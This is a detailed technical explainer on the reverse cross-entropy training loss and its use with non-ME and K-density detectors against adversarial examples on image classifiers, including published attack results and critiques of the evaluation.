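In the proof, the square comes from two factors of $L-1$. Each wrong class has a probability of only about $1/(L-1)$ in the reverse network, so the true class's probability is at most about $\alpha(L-1)$ times a wrong class's. Taking reciprocals inverts this ratio, so each wrong class ends up with at most about $\alpha(L-1)$ times the probability of the true class. Summing over the $L-1$ wrong classes gives the second factor.

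Under the second part of the theorem, the wrong classes end up with nearly equal probabilities. In the example they are exactly equal, so suppose instead that the reverse network gives two of them probabilities of 0.1102 and 0.1120. Negation reduces the difference between them from 0.0018 to about 0.00013, which is within the bound of 0.00016.

Pang and colleagues contrast this with ordinary training, where the corresponding difference shrinks only in proportion to $\alpha$. The comparison slightly favors RCE, because they measure its $\alpha$ before negation, which enlarges the error. But RCE still does better at equal confidence. An ordinary network that gives the true class 0.925 could put the remaining 0.075 on a single wrong class without increasing the cross-entropy.

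### Label smoothing taken to its limit

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so a model can always lower it by becoming more confident in the true class. Label smoothing mildly counteracts this by moving a little of the target probability from the true class to the others, so that complete certainty no longer gives the lowest loss. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* spread 10% of the target evenly over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and accuracy improved by about 0.2 percentage points.

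Pang and colleagues reach RCE by way of a similar loss. They start with cross-entropy and add the reverse loss with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L_\lambda = -\log p_y - \frac{\lambda}{L-1} \sum_{i \neq y} \log p_i$$

Up to a constant factor, this is cross-entropy against a smoothed label, with $1/(1+\lambda)$ for the true class and an equal share of the rest for each wrong class. With ten classes, the targets are:

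| $\lambda$ | True class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| No limit (RCE) | 0 | 0.111 |

Ordinary label smoothing corresponds to the rows near the top of this table. At $\lambda$ = 9, the target is the same for every image, so the network learns nothing from it. Above 9, the true class has the lowest target, and only negation can recover the right label. As $\lambda$ grows without bound, the first term of the loss becomes negligible next to the second, and minimising $L_\lambda$ becomes the same as minimising RCE.

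Any positive, finite $\lambda$ leaves a bias. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, a network that fits the target perfectly gives the true class a probability of 0.909 instead of 1. Negation alone doesn't remove the bias, since with $\lambda$ = 99 the negated target for the true class is only 0.55. In the limit of infinite $\lambda$, the target for the true class is exactly zero before negation, and as the reverse network's output approaches that target, the true class's probability after negation approaches one. Pang and colleagues therefore describe RCE as unbiased.

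This holds only if each image has one certain label. Suppose people call a blurred photograph a truck 80% of the time and a car 20% of the time, and never a ship. Averaged over those labels, cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives truck, car and ship probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. RCE is lowest when the reverse network gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, which negation turns into 0.69, 0.17 and 0.14. The network still returns "truck", but it gives "ship" a probability of 14%. The probabilities from an RCE network are a poor guide to how ambiguous an image is.

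A conference reviewer of Pang and colleagues' paper called the loss "not strictly new" but considered the analysis and its use for detection valuable.

### A thousand classes

The factor $(L-1)^2$ grows quickly, from 81 for ten classes to 9,801 for a hundred and 998,001 for a thousand. To guarantee the same 0.081 limit on the error with a thousand classes, $\alpha$ has to be 12,321 times smaller than with ten, or about 0.00000008. The figures below come from the formulas above, with the wrong classes equal throughout, rather than from an experiment.

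| Classes | Fall in RCE loss from equal probabilities to a perfect fit | Reverse probability of the true class for a final 0.925 | Logit gap for a final 0.925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.001 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.000008 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00000008 | 9.4 |

With a thousand classes, an untrained network starts with a reverse probability of 0.001 for the true class, so this value does not indicate any learning.

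The logit gap, by contrast, only doubles between ten classes and a thousand, and a network trained with cross-entropy needs the same gap to reach 0.925. A large network should be able to represent this gap easily, but it is hard to reach with RCE because the gradients are so small. If all classes start with equal probabilities, RCE's gradient on the final logits has the same direction as cross-entropy's but is $L-1$ times weaker, which is 9 times for ten classes and 999 times for a thousand. When the final probability has reached 0.925, cross-entropy's gradient on the true class's logit still has a magnitude of 0.075. RCE's equals the reverse probability in the table, which is 75 times smaller with ten classes and over 900,000 times smaller with a thousand. A higher learning rate could make up for the weak gradient at the start, but no single rate would suit both stages.

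RCE might still work on ImageNet, because the label is right whenever the true class has the lowest reverse probability, even if the final confidence is far below 0.925. An optimiser that rescales small gradients might also help. Only an experiment could show whether it does work, and there doesn't seem to be a published one. Pang and colleagues tested RCE on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. The paper's code, *Reverse Cross Entropy Training* by Pang, Du and colleagues, covers the same two datasets. One of the paper's reviewers asked for a test on ImageNet.

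### No worst-case problem

Unlike the min-max objective of adversarial training, RCE training minimises an average loss over unaltered images:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L_{\text{RCE}}(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

RCE training uses no inner maximisation, perturbation budget or attack, so it is robust optimisation only in the loose sense that its designers hope for a more robust system. Without an attack to run, a training step takes about as much computation as with cross-entropy. In their conference slides, Pang and colleagues describe correctly classifying adversarial examples as the optimal strategy, though difficult and computationally demanding, and detecting them as a suboptimal strategy that needs little computation.

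Theorem 2 limits the error only when the reverse network's output for a particular image is close to the reverse label. If an attacker alters the image, the output may no longer be close to that label, and the theorem then gives no limit on the error. A photograph can therefore have a low RCE loss even if there is an adversarial example one brightness step away.

Wiyatno and colleagues nevertheless write that RCE makes a network more robust in general than cross-entropy does. The early version of the paper makes a similar claim. It tested only FGSM, but used a theoretical analysis to predict good results against other attacks. That analysis concerns distances between final hidden vectors, but a tiny change to the pixels can move a hidden vector far. Experiments with strong attacks are therefore needed to determine whether RCE makes attacks harder.

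RCE and adversarial training are compatible, and Pang and colleagues suggest combining them. One way would be to put the RCE loss inside the min-max objective. The combined method would be robust optimisation in the strict sense, but it would require running an attack at every training step, which RCE training alone does not.

### The other reverse cross-entropy

A different loss has the same name and abbreviation. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, deal with training sets in which some of the labels are wrong. They reverse the roles of the label $q$ and the prediction $p$ in the formula for cross-entropy:

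$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i = -A\,(1 - p_y)$$

The label is zero for every wrong class, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so this loss replaces that logarithm with a negative constant $A$, such as −4. For the truck photograph, the wrong classes have a total probability of 0.295, so the loss is 4 × 0.295 = 1.18. It depends only on the true class's probability, so unlike Pang and colleagues' loss, it doesn't change with how the network divides the rest between car and ship.

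| | Pang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they reverse | The label | The roles of label and prediction |
| Trained network's ranking of the true class | Lowest, until negation | Highest |
| Split among wrong classes | Affects the loss | Doesn't affect it |
| Purpose | Detecting adversarial examples | Tolerating wrong labels |

The loss tolerates wrong labels because its sum over all possible labels is the same whatever the network predicts. Replacing labels at random with other classes therefore only scales down the average loss and adds a constant, so the best classifier stays the same. Wang and colleagues prove this for error rates below $1 - 1/L$, where $L$ is the number of classes (90% for ten classes), assuming that training finds the global minimum. Training with this loss alone converges slowly in practice, so they add it to ordinary cross-entropy and call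 the sum symmetric cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the training labels wrong, test accuracy was 85.3% with the combined loss and 78.7% with cross-entropy alone.

This second meaning is still in use. *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* (2024) adapts the combined loss to reinforcement learning, and *NLKI* (2025) applies it to models that answer questions about pictures. In research on adversarial examples, *Soften to Defend* (2024), which tries to reduce robust overfitting in adversarial training, relates its method to symmetric cross-entropy and uses "reverse CE" in Wang and colleagues' sense. The name could therefore mean either loss in a paper on robustness, but a formula that sums logarithms over the wrong classes identifies the loss of Pang and colleagues.

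## Rejecting suspicious images with a reverse cross-entropy model

An attacker can still push an image across a decision boundary of a network trained with reverse cross-entropy. The defence therefore depends on the detector, which accepts the network's label only if the image's score is above a threshold.

Pang and colleagues justify detection by arguing that a trained network's boundaries are fixed, so some nearly identical images will always fall on opposite sides of a boundary and get different labels. Retraining moves the boundaries, but a capable attacker can look for new pairs. These points are true, but they don't show that correct classification is hopeless, because the attacker needs ordinary photographs to lie close to a boundary, and adversarial training can move the boundaries away from them.

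### Non-ME

An obvious score for deciding which images to reject is the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to the predicted class. Confidence is a reasonable guide on ordinary test images, which resemble the training images. But an attacker can look for images unlike any in the training set, on which the network has to extrapolate and may be confidently wrong.

Pang and colleagues therefore propose a score that ignores the predicted class and looks at how evenly the network divides the remaining probability. They call it non-ME, the entropy of the non-maximal elements. If $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and $p_i$ are the probabilities, then

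$$\text{non-ME}(x) = -\sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} q_i \log q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \neq \hat{y}} p_j}$$

The ordinary network gave the truck photograph probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 for truck, car and ship. Leaving out truck and rescaling gives 0.881 and 0.119, so non-ME is 0.881 × 0.127 + 0.119 × 2.127, or about 0.37. If the network had given car and ship 0.1475 each, the rescaled values would both be 0.5 and non-ME would be log 2, or 0.69, the maximum for three classes. For $L$ classes the maximum is $\log(L-1)$, or 2.20 for ten. A detector with a threshold of 0.6 would reject the uneven prediction and accept the even one, although both have a confidence of 0.705.

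RCE training makes this score useful by teaching the network to give ordinary images nearly equal probabilities for the wrong classes. Suppose a ten-class RCE network gives a truck photograph 0.925 for truck and about 0.008 for each other class, for a non-ME of 2.20. An attacker then moves the image just across the boundary with "ship". Ship and truck now each have about 0.46, with ship barely ahead, and the other eight classes have 0.01 each. Non-ME falls to 0.73 because truck is now one of the non-maximal classes and has 85% of those classes' total probability.

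### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 in Pang and colleagues' paper describes what happens to an attacker who has to avoid such a fall. It concerns the final hidden vector, from which the last layer computes the logits. The attacker may move this vector but has to keep the gaps between the wrong classes' logits fixed, which also keeps non-ME fixed. At the boundary, the predicted class ties with its strongest rival $k$, and its probability is

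$$\frac{1}{2 + \sum_{i \neq \hat{y}, k} e^{z_i - z_k}}$$

The truck photograph has logits of 2 for truck, 1 for car and −1 for ship, so the gap between car and ship is 2. Lowering the truck logit until it ties with car gives a confidence of 1/(2 + e^−2), or 0.468. If car and ship had started with equal logits, all three classes would tie at the boundary and the confidence would be 1/3. With $L$ classes, an image whose wrong classes have equal logits reaches the boundary with a confidence of $1/L$, which the theorem proves is the lowest value for any starting point. For ten classes that is 0.1, whereas an attacker who could suppress the other eight classes could cross the boundary with a confidence of almost 0.5.

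Keeping the gaps fixed is a stricter condition than keeping non-ME fixed, because different gaps can give the same non-ME. The two conditions coincide only when non-ME is at its maximum, where all the wrong classes have equal probability. A real detector has to accept scores somewhat below the maximum. With three classes and a threshold of 0.6, the attacker can split the remaining probability about 71 to 29 between the other two classes and cross the boundary with a confidence of 0.42.

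The theorem's limit applies only at the boundary. An attacker who goes past it can reach a point where the wrong label has high confidence and all the other classes, including the true one, are equally unlikely. For example, logits of −1, 2 and −1 for truck, car and ship give "car" a probability of 0.91 and the maximum non-ME of 0.69. The theorem implies a longer crossing in the space of hidden vectors, but it doesn't establish how large a change to the pixels that takes.

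### K-density

Pang and colleagues' main tests use another score, K-density, which Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017 and Carlini and Wagner evaded the same year. K-density is high when an image's final hidden vector lies close to those of training images from the predicted class. Writing $h(x)$ for the hidden vector and $N$ for the number of training images $x_i$ in class $\hat{y}$, the score with a Gaussian kernel is

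$$\text{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i:\, y_i = \hat{y}} \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|h(x) - h(x_i)\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 and the class has three training images. A new image whose hidden vector is 0.5, 0.5 and 1 away from theirs has a K-density of (0.78 + 0.78 + 0.37)/3, or 0.64. An image whose hidden vector is 2 away from all three has a K-density of 0.018. A threshold of 0.1 would accept the first image and reject the second.

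K-density can catch an image that non-ME misses. An image wrongly classified as a car with high confidence passes the non-ME test if the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes, but its hidden vector may still be far from those of real cars. RCE is supposed to help K-density too. It pushes the hidden vectors of each class's training images towards a thin region where the wrong classes get equal probability, so an altered image that falls outside the region should have a low density.

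### Attacks that ignore the detector

Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-32, a 32-layer network with shortcut connections, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with each loss. They first attacked the networks alone, as an oblivious attacker would. Their Carlini-Wagner attack used 9 rounds of binary search of up to 10,000 steps each. They also ran a high-confidence version with a larger $\kappa$.

They measured the size of a change by its distortion, the root-mean-square change per pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale. Dividing the distortion by 255 and multiplying by the square root of the number of values per image gives the L2 norm on the 0-to-1 scale. That square root is 55.4 for CIFAR-10 and 28 for MNIST.

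According to Pang and colleagues' conference slides, both versions of the attack had to change images at least 18% more, on average, for the RCE network than for the cross-entropy (CE) network on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the average distortion ranged from 0.65 for the standard attack on the CE network to 1.81 for the high-confidence attack on the RCE network. The corresponding figures on MNIST were 8.63 and 23.2.

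The CIFAR-10 figures convert to L2 norms of about 0.14 and 0.39. The lower one is close to the 0.17 that Carlini and Wagner measured on another undefended network. RCE training made the attack harder, but without the detector the average successful change was still below 0.5, the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10.

### How well the scores separate the images

To test the scores, Pang and colleagues used the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary image scores higher than a randomly chosen adversarial example. On a scale from 0 to 100, 100 means perfect separation, 50 means no better than guessing, and a value near 0 means that the adversarial examples nearly always score higher.

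The table gives the CIFAR-10 results from Pang and colleagues' conference poster. ILCM alters an image in repeated steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. JSMA alters a few selected pixels, at most 100 per image here.

| Attack | Confidence, CE | Confidence, RCE | Non-ME, CE | Non-ME, RCE | K-density, CE | K-density, RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.5 | 92.6 | 66.9 | 91.4 | 99.7 | 98.0 |
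| BIM | 0.0 | 0.7 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ILCM | 16.4 | 64.1 | 37.1 | 77.8 | 84.2 | 93.9 |
| JSMA | 99.2 | 99.5 | 27.3 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 95.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.5 | 99.6 | 50.2 | 94.7 | 95.3 | 98.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 0.0 | 0.2 | 28.8 | 53.6 | 75.4 | 91.8 |

RCE raised K-density's AUC from 95.3 to 98.2 for the standard Carlini-Wagner attack and from 75.4 to 91.8 for the high-confidence version, but lowered it slightly for FGSM, from 99.7 to 98.0. On MNIST, RCE improved all three scores for every attack, and K-density again gained most for the high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack, rising from 91.1 to 99.6.

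The standard Carlini-Wagner attack is easy to detect because its images stop at the decision boundary. Confidence alone separates them with an AUC of 99.5, even on the CE network. Confidence fails completely against the high-confidence version of the attack, and the AUC of non-ME on the RCE network falls to 53.6, barely better than guessing. That drop is consistent with the gap in Theorem 1 beyond the boundary. K-density still detects the high-confidence images on the RCE network, so that network's good result against this attack depends on the choice of score.

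An AUC doesn't give the share of adversarial examples that a detector would miss in use. With an AUC of 91.8, the scores of adversarial and ordinary images might overlap moderately, so a stricter threshold would catch more attacks but also reject more ordinary images. The AUC would be the same if 8.2% of the adversarial examples scored above every ordinary image and the rest scored below every one. No threshold could then catch that 8.2% without rejecting all ordinary images.

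Pang and colleagues also tested whether the detector flags harmless noise as an attack. They added random noise of up to 0.04, about ten brightness steps, to CIFAR-10 images, and both networks still had low error rates. On the CE network, however, the noisy images had quite different K-density scores from clean ones and couldn't be distinguished from JSMA or high-confidence Carlini-Wagner images. On the RCE network, noisy and clean images had similar scores, and the adversarial examples had different ones. This is useful evidence for the RCE loss, since camera photographs contain noise.

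For the FGSM tests in the early version of the paper, Pang and colleagues mixed 10,000 ordinary test images with 10,000 altered ones and scored them with confidence, non-ME or a combination of the two called the J-score. Non-ME rejected many altered images at low thresholds, while confidence did so only at high ones, and the J-score performed best across the range. They also ran FGSM with the RCE loss instead of cross-entropy. Attacks using cross-entropy were stronger even on networks trained with RCE, so the loss used in training isn't necessarily the best one for an attacker.

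### The attack on network and detector together

For the white-box test, Pang and colleagues followed Carlini and Wagner's approach of adding a term for K-density to the usual attack:

$$\min_{x'}\; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(f(x') + f_2(x')\big), \qquad f_2(x') = \max\big(-\log \text{KD}(x') - \eta,\; 0\big)$$

The loss $f$ is the margin between logits, as before. The new term $f_2$ is zero once the density reaches a threshold set by $\eta$. With $\eta$ = 1, for example, the image above with a density of 0.64 has $f_2$ = 0, because −log 0.64 is 0.44, which is less than $\eta$. The image with a density of 0.018 has $f_2$ = 3, so the attack would keep altering it.

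Pang and colleagues report the average distortion and the share of attack images that still had $f_2$ above zero at the end. The L2 norms in the last column are conversions.

| Dataset | Loss | Share that missed the density target | Average distortion | Approximate L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CE | 0.01 | 17.12 | 1.88 |
| MNIST | RCE | 0.77 | 31.59 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | CE | 0.00 | 1.26 | 0.27 |
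| CIFAR-10 | RCE | 0.12 | 3.89 | 0.85 |

On MNIST, most attacks on the RCE network failed to reach the target. On CIFAR-10, 88% succeeded, so the defence mostly made the attacker use larger changes, about three times as large as on the CE network. Averaged over the two datasets, the attack took about 700 seconds per image on the CE network and 1,300 on the RCE network, compared with about 50 for the standard Carlini-Wagner attack. That would discourage an attacker who needs thousands of images rather than one.

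### Is the noise visible?

Pang and colleagues say that the successful attack images for the RCE network have visible noise, which would matter if a person might see them. This is easy to believe on MNIST, where a distortion of 31.59 is about 12% of the full brightness range and shows up as grey marks on a black background.

The CIFAR-10 figure supports the claim much less. A distortion of 3.89 is 1.5% of the range, or about four brightness steps per value. A typical FGSM change with the standard limit of 8/255 has an L2 norm of 1.74, about twice this attack's 0.85. Four steps spread evenly over a photograph are hard to see. If the attack concentrated the same distortion on 5% of the values, each would change by about 17 steps, which could be visible in a smooth area such as sky. The figure is also an average, so some images will have changed more. The example images may well show noise,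 but the average doesn't establish that most attack images would.

The change can still be significant without being visible. In this experiment, RCE and K-density together raised the average L2 norm of a successful attack to 0.85, above the usual budget of 0.5. For the CE network, the norm was 0.27, well below the budget.

### The density target

Pang and colleagues set $\eta$ to the median over the training images, so the attacker had to produce an image that looked more typical of the wrong class than half of the training images did of their own classes. A detector with that threshold would reject about half of all ordinary images, so it would be useless in practice.

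If the detector instead rejected 5% of ordinary images, an attack image would need a higher density than only 50 of every 1,000 ordinary images, rather than 500. Some of the images that missed the median would pass, so the shares of 0.12 and 0.77 overstate how often a practical detector would have stopped this attack. The distortions of 3.89 and 31.59 probably overstate the necessary change too, because the attack kept raising the density after a practical threshold would have accepted the image. The attack on the CE network had the same kind of target, so the comparison between the losses is fairer than the absolute figures, though it could also change at a realistic threshold.

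### The high-confidence attack that always failed

With $\kappa$ = 0, the white-box attack fools the K-density detector but leaves the wrong class barely ahead, so a second check on confidence would catch it. Pang and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with $\kappa$ = 5, which requires the wrong class to be about 148 times as probable as the runner-up. None of the resulting images reached the density target on either dataset with either loss. They conclude that this attack has difficulty fooling the confidence and K-density checks together.

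The result isn't evidence for RCE, since the CE networks did equally well. It is also weak evidence for combining the two scores, because images that meet both conditions almost certainly exist. With no limit on the size of the change, the attack could turn an image into a training photograph of the wrong class. Half of the training images reach the median density by definition, and a well-trained network should classify many of them with a logit lead above 5. The search failed to find such images, probably because the three terms of the objective conflicted and the optimiser got stuck.

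The same reasoning applies to the 77% of attacks that missed the target on MNIST. With enough change to the image, every attack should have been able to reach its target. The figure therefore measures how often this particular search failed against the RCE network, and a better search might succeed much more often.

### Attacks transferred from a second network

For the black-box test, Pang and colleagues generated adversarial examples on a ResNet-32 and gave them to a deeper ResNet-56. These are the AUCs for K-density on CIFAR-10:

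| Network under attack | Images made on a CE network | Images made on an RCE network |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CE | 75.0 | 90.8 |
| ResNet-56, RCE | 89.1 | 84.9 |

In both rows, the images were harder to detect when the attacker's network had been trained with the same loss as the target. An attacker who knows or guesses that the target uses RCE can train an RCE substitute, so the fair comparison is between 75.0 and 84.9, a gain of about ten points, rather than between 75.0 and 89.1. The AUCs also don't show how many of the transferred images the ResNet-56 misclassified. An image that the network still labels correctly doesn't help the attacker, even if the detector accepts it.

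### Separating the loss from the detector

NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published three reviews of it. One reviewer considered the evaluation sound but asked how much of the protection came from K-density and how much from RCE, and suggested testing each without the other. The reviewer also thought the paper could drop a section on attacks not designed to evade the defence, calling that problem "uninteresting" and already solved.

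The published results partly separate the effects of the training loss and the detection score. For the high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, using confidence as the detection score on the CE network gives an AUC of 0.0. Changing only the loss to RCE raises the AUC to 0.2, while changing only the score to K-density raises it to 75.4. Changing both raises it to 91.8. Most of the improvement over this very weak baseline comes from K-density, and RCE adds a further 16 points.

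The distortions needed by attackers who know about the defense suggest a larger role for the loss. On CIFAR-10, the standard attack on a CE network without a detector needed an average distortion of 0.65. Adding K-density and making the attack account for it roughly doubled this to 1.26. Switching from CE to RCE alone increased it by less than half. With both changes, the attack needed a distortion of 3.89, six times the original and much more than multiplying the two separate effects would give. RCE seems mainly to make K-density harder to evade, which is also how the poster presents it. However, the density target was always the training median, and a lower target might shrink the combined effect.

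Another of the NIPS reviewers called the detector's AUC poor and suspected that it would reject many ordinary images. The reviewer also pointed out that an attacker may want rejections. If a partly self-driving car hands control to the driver whenever the detector rejects an image, someone could alter road signs to keep triggering it. This attacker only needs to give the image a low density, which should be easier than evading the detector with a wrong label and a high density. The reviewer asked for tests of attacks meant only to disable the system, but the published results don't include any.

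### DeepFool and adversarial training

The published tests don't include DeepFool, and no later work seems to have tried it on an RCE network. A standard run would probably be a weak test of the detector, because DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, as the standard Carlini-Wagner attack does. The true class would still be a close runner-up, so a threshold on either confidence or non-ME would probably reject the image. Testing the whole defence would require adding the detector's threshold to DeepFool as another boundary, and each step would have to keep the image on the accepted side while moving it towards the wrong class. DeepFool could be more useful for checking distances to the decision boundary with the detector off, although it tends to overestimate them.

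Pang and colleagues also report no measurements of an adversarially trained network, and no later study seems to have compared adversarial training with reverse cross-entropy training under the same attack.

The existing figures don't allow a fair comparison, because results for adversarial training give robust accuracy within a fixed budget, while results for RCE give AUCs and average distortions. An average L2 norm of 0.85 could mean that every image needed a change of about that size, so the defence would withstand this attack on nearly all images at a budget of 0.5. It could also mean that half the images needed only 0.2 and the other half 1.5, so the attack would succeed on half of them at that budget. A fair comparison would set the detector's threshold at an acceptable rate of false alarms, then count the images that an adaptive attack can change, within the budget, so that they are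 misclassified and still accepted by the detector. Someone could get these counts by rerunning Pang and colleagues' white-box attack with a realistic density target and recording the distance for each image.

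## Attacks tailored to new losses and detectors

Pang and colleagues designed reverse cross-entropy (RCE) and also ran the white-box test of it. Independent researchers have often broken defences that had passed their designers' own tests. They have broken K-density, the detection score that RCE relies on most, and a later loss from Pang's group. These breaks are only indirect evidence about RCE, since none involved a network trained with it.

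### How Carlini and Wagner evaded K-density

Carlini and Wagner first tested whether a detector that rejects inputs with low K-density could catch their standard attack on ordinary networks when the attacker ignored the detector. It worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, because 80% of the adversarial examples there had a higher density than the images they came from.

This conflicts with the RCE paper, where K-density separated standard Carlini-Wagner examples from ordinary CIFAR-10 images with an AUC of 95.3 even on the cross-entropy network. If 80% of adversarial examples score higher than their own originals, the AUC can't be above 68, however the scores are distributed. The two groups used different networks and perhaps different kernel bandwidths. K-density probably depends heavily on such details, so a good result on one network is weak evidence about another.

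On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner had to adapt their attack. They first ran the standard attack to get an image that the classifier mislabeled, then ran a second search from that image with the density term added to the loss. This let them use a different weight $c$ in each stage. To save time, they estimated the density from 100 random training images.

The average L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to start noticing the changes. In the RCE paper, the adaptive attack also roughly doubled the distortion for the cross-entropy network on MNIST. Keeping the training data secret didn't help the defender, because an attacker who estimated the density from a separate 5% of the data succeeded with the same distortion.

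Carlini and Wagner believe that K-density did better on MNIST because it acts like a nearest-neighbour classifier on the hidden vectors, and earlier work had found a similar classifier effective against adversarial digits. This would make sense if the hidden vectors of digits form tighter clusters than those of photographs, but they report no measurements of the clusters. RCE training is supposed to tighten the clusters, so the failure of K-density on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks doesn't show how well it works on RCE networks.

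### The attack on the Max-Mahalanobis loss

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and broke all of them. The designers of nearly all these defences had already done an adaptive evaluation. The Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss, which Pang and other co-authors published in 2020, was an exception. Tramèr and colleagues chose it to represent defences that replace cross-entropy.

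They describe MMC as a stronger version of a defence in "Pang et al., 2018". Their reference list shows that this citation refers to *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, not the RCE paper, which appeared in the same year. MMC is a different loss from RCE, so breaking MMC doesn't break RCE.

MMC assigns each class $i$ a centre $\mu_i$ in feature space. Training pulls the feature vector $g(x)$ of each image towards the centre of its true class, and the network returns the class with the nearest centre. To run standard attacks, its designers used the negative distances to the centres as logits and applied softmax to them.

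Tramèr and colleagues first looked at these logits and found that the highest was typically near 0 and the others were near −200. Gaps that large leave cross-entropy with no usable gradient, as with the truck network whose logits were multiplied by 1,000.

They next tried dividing the logits by a large constant, which had defeated defensive distillation. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 24% to 18%. The attack succeeded only partially, but the drop was a warning sign, because rescaling the logits shouldn't make an attack stronger if its gradients are already useful.

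The final attack dropped softmax and cross-entropy and aimed directly at the centre of a wrong class:

$$L(x') = \|g(x') - \mu_i\|_2^2$$

Minimising this loss moves the feature vector towards $\mu_i$, and the label changes once a wrong centre is the nearest. The gradient with respect to the feature vector is $2(g(x') - \mu_i)$, which grows with distance from the centre, so it guides the search clearly from the start. Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack against every wrong class in turn and reduced accuracy to under 0.5% with a budget of 0.031.

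The RCE paper's white-box test avoids this weakness because it uses the Carlini-Wagner loss on logits. But it is open to a broader criticism from Tramèr and colleagues, who found that designers often reuse an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Pang and colleagues tested RCE with the attack that Carlini and Wagner had built against K-density on ordinary networks, including its median density target.

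The thirteen broken defences also included ADP, the method that trains several networks to make different predictions. ADP resembles RCE in that part of its training loss acts only on the probabilities outside the top class. But ADP uses those probabilities to make the networks differ, whereas RCE makes the wrong classes equally probable.

### A changed loss under DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, tested changed losses with both DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They trained three versions of the same network. The first used cross-entropy. The second kept softmax but minimised the mean squared error between the probabilities and the ordinary label. The third replaced the labels with random codewords, lists of 128 numbers between −1 and 1, and returned the class whose codeword was nearest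 to the network's output. These are their accuracies on CIFAR-10 under untargeted attacks:

| Training | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool, 10 rounds | DeepFool, 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.2% | 15.9% | 3.1% |
| Squared error | 3.9% | 11.2% | 6.1% |
| Squared error with codewords | 58.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% |

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both seem to have gotten stuck on the codeword network, which looks far more robust than the others. Neither attack limits the size of the change, so both should succeed on nearly every image. Giving DeepFool four times as many rounds made almost no difference, and raising the starting value of $c$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0.01 to 10 made almost none either.

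The reason is simple for Carlini-Wagner. The attack assumes that the highest output belongs to the predicted class, whereas the codeword network has 128 outputs and none of them is a class score. Saito and Roy therefore wrote a tailored version that compares the distances to the codewords. When each attack had to reach a randomly chosen class, the success rates on the codeword network were:

| Dataset | Standard attack | Tailored attack |
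|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.6% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.2% | 86.8% |

Saito and Roy treat the remaining failures as a sign that the codeword network is more robust, since both attacks succeeded every time on the cross-entropy network. But with no limit on the change, a failure more likely means that the search needs improving. Their other results also suggest a problem with the search. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the codeword network's accuracy was 83.9% under PGD but 60.4% under the single-step FGSM, which is a warning sign of misleading gradients.

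An RCE network is easier to test than the codeword network. It has one logit per class, and after negation the highest logit belongs to the predicted class. Both standard attacks therefore optimize toward the right label, although their objectives still don't include the detector.

### What a sound test of RCE would need

The direct evidence about RCE comes from its designers' white-box test, in which successful attacks needed larger changes to the image than they did against the cross-entropy network. Given the history of similar defences, a better attack would probably need smaller changes, but we can't infer from that history how much smaller, or whether RCE would lose all its advantage over cross-entropy.

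A sound test would start with an attack designed against RCE and K-density together. Tramèr and colleagues advise keeping the attack's loss as simple as possible, and one of their other attacks, on a classifier with a different detector, could serve as a model. They changed the attacked image until its internal features matched those of an unaltered image from another class. On CIFAR-10, this fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

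The same idea should apply to RCE, because the label, confidence, non-ME and K-density all depend on the final hidden vector. If an attacker altered a photograph of a truck so that its hidden vector matched that of a typical photograph of a car, the network would classify it as a car and all three scores would look normal. The attacker could then minimize a single distance between hidden vectors instead of combining the separate loss terms that probably interfered with each other in the designers' high-confidence test. Only an experiment could show how much the pixels would have to change.

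The tester would also have to investigate why an attack fails. Carlini and Wagner attacked another detector, which measures how much a network's answers vary when parts of it are switched off at random. It still detected 60% of the adversarial examples from their first adaptive attack, so a tester who stopped there would have reported a strong defence. They found that the loss was hard to optimise because the detection score was computed from probabilities instead of logits, and they changed their approach.

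A useful check for RCE is to first attack it with no limit on how much the image can change, and improve the attack until it nearly always succeeds, before measuring results under a limit. The tester should also put the same effort into attacking a network trained with cross-entropy that uses the same detector.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

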